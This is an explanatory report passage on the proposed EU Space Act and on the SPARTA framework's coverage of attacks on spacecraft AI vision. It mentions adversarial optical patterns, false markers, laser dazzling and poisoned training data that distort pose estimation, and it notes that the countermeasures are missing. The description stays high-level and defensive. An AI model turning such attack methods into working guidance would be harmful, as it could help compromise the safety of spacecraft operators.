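The European Commission sent the Council and Parliament its proposal for an EU Space Act in June 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026). The Act would set common rules on safety, cybersecurity, resilience and sustainability. The Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026) reports that member states thought the text was moving in the right direction but still disagreed about its scope, its treatment of satellites with both civil and military uses, and its governance.

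E+H's *EU Space Act vs NIS2*, an analysis by a law firm, explains that the original proposal emphasised a separate cybersecurity regime for space. A compromise text of 30 March 2026 would instead bring the sector into the EU's existing cybersecurity framework, including the NIS2 directive. That might improve security at control centres and suppliers, but a general duty to manage cyber risk does not specify how to test a pose network.

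The Act does not appear to have become law by December 2026. The International Bar Association's *EU Space Act*, written after the March compromise, notes that Parliament had yet to adopt its first-reading position. Agence Europe's *member states note progress on space act* reports that the EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, hoped for an agreement in the second half of 2026. Even after an agreement, operators would need the final text and its start dates to know their duties.

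#### Has SPARTA answered the criticism?

Thummala and colleagues complained in 2024 that SPARTA treated attacks on AI mainly as a way to avoid detection and neglected physical changes that mislead onboard vision. The Aerospace Corporation's SPARTA entry *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys (CCD)* (2025) partly addresses this criticism. It describes attacks on a spacecraft's cameras, lidar and the software that combines their data. The examples include false visual markers and optical patterns tuned to the spacecraft's detection algorithms, and one listed effect is a distorted estimate of relative position and motion. The corporation created the entry in April 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

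Even so, the entry belongs to SPARTA's "defense evasion" category. Its main scenario is an attacker hiding an approach to someone else's spacecraft, though the description also fits a chaser misled by the satellite it is meant to inspect. New Space Economy's *The SPARTA Matrix* lists the techniques in version 3.2, released on 11 March 2026. In the "execution" category, which covers what an attacker does after gaining access, poisoned training data appears to be the only entry specifically about AI. Altered camera images would come under the general entry on false sensor data.

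The eight countermeasures in the camouflage entry are less useful here. They include tracking nearby objects, moving away, monitoring telemetry and detecting intrusions on board. Optical filters can block a laser unless it uses a wavelength the camera needs. A shutter can limit long exposure, but may close too late to prevent damage from a short pulse. None of the eight involves adversarial training, testing a model on misleading patterns or measuring how far its pose estimate can move.

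These entries also leave two other parts of the criticism unanswered, because they do not explain how the risks differ between a model trained on the ground and one that keeps learning in flight, or which design choices make a pose network easier to attack. The Aerospace Corporation now sorts SPARTA's countermeasures into three tiers, based on their effectiveness, feasibility and cost. The tiers help mission planners decide which general protections to adopt first, but they do not help an engineer choose between direct regression and a keypoint method.
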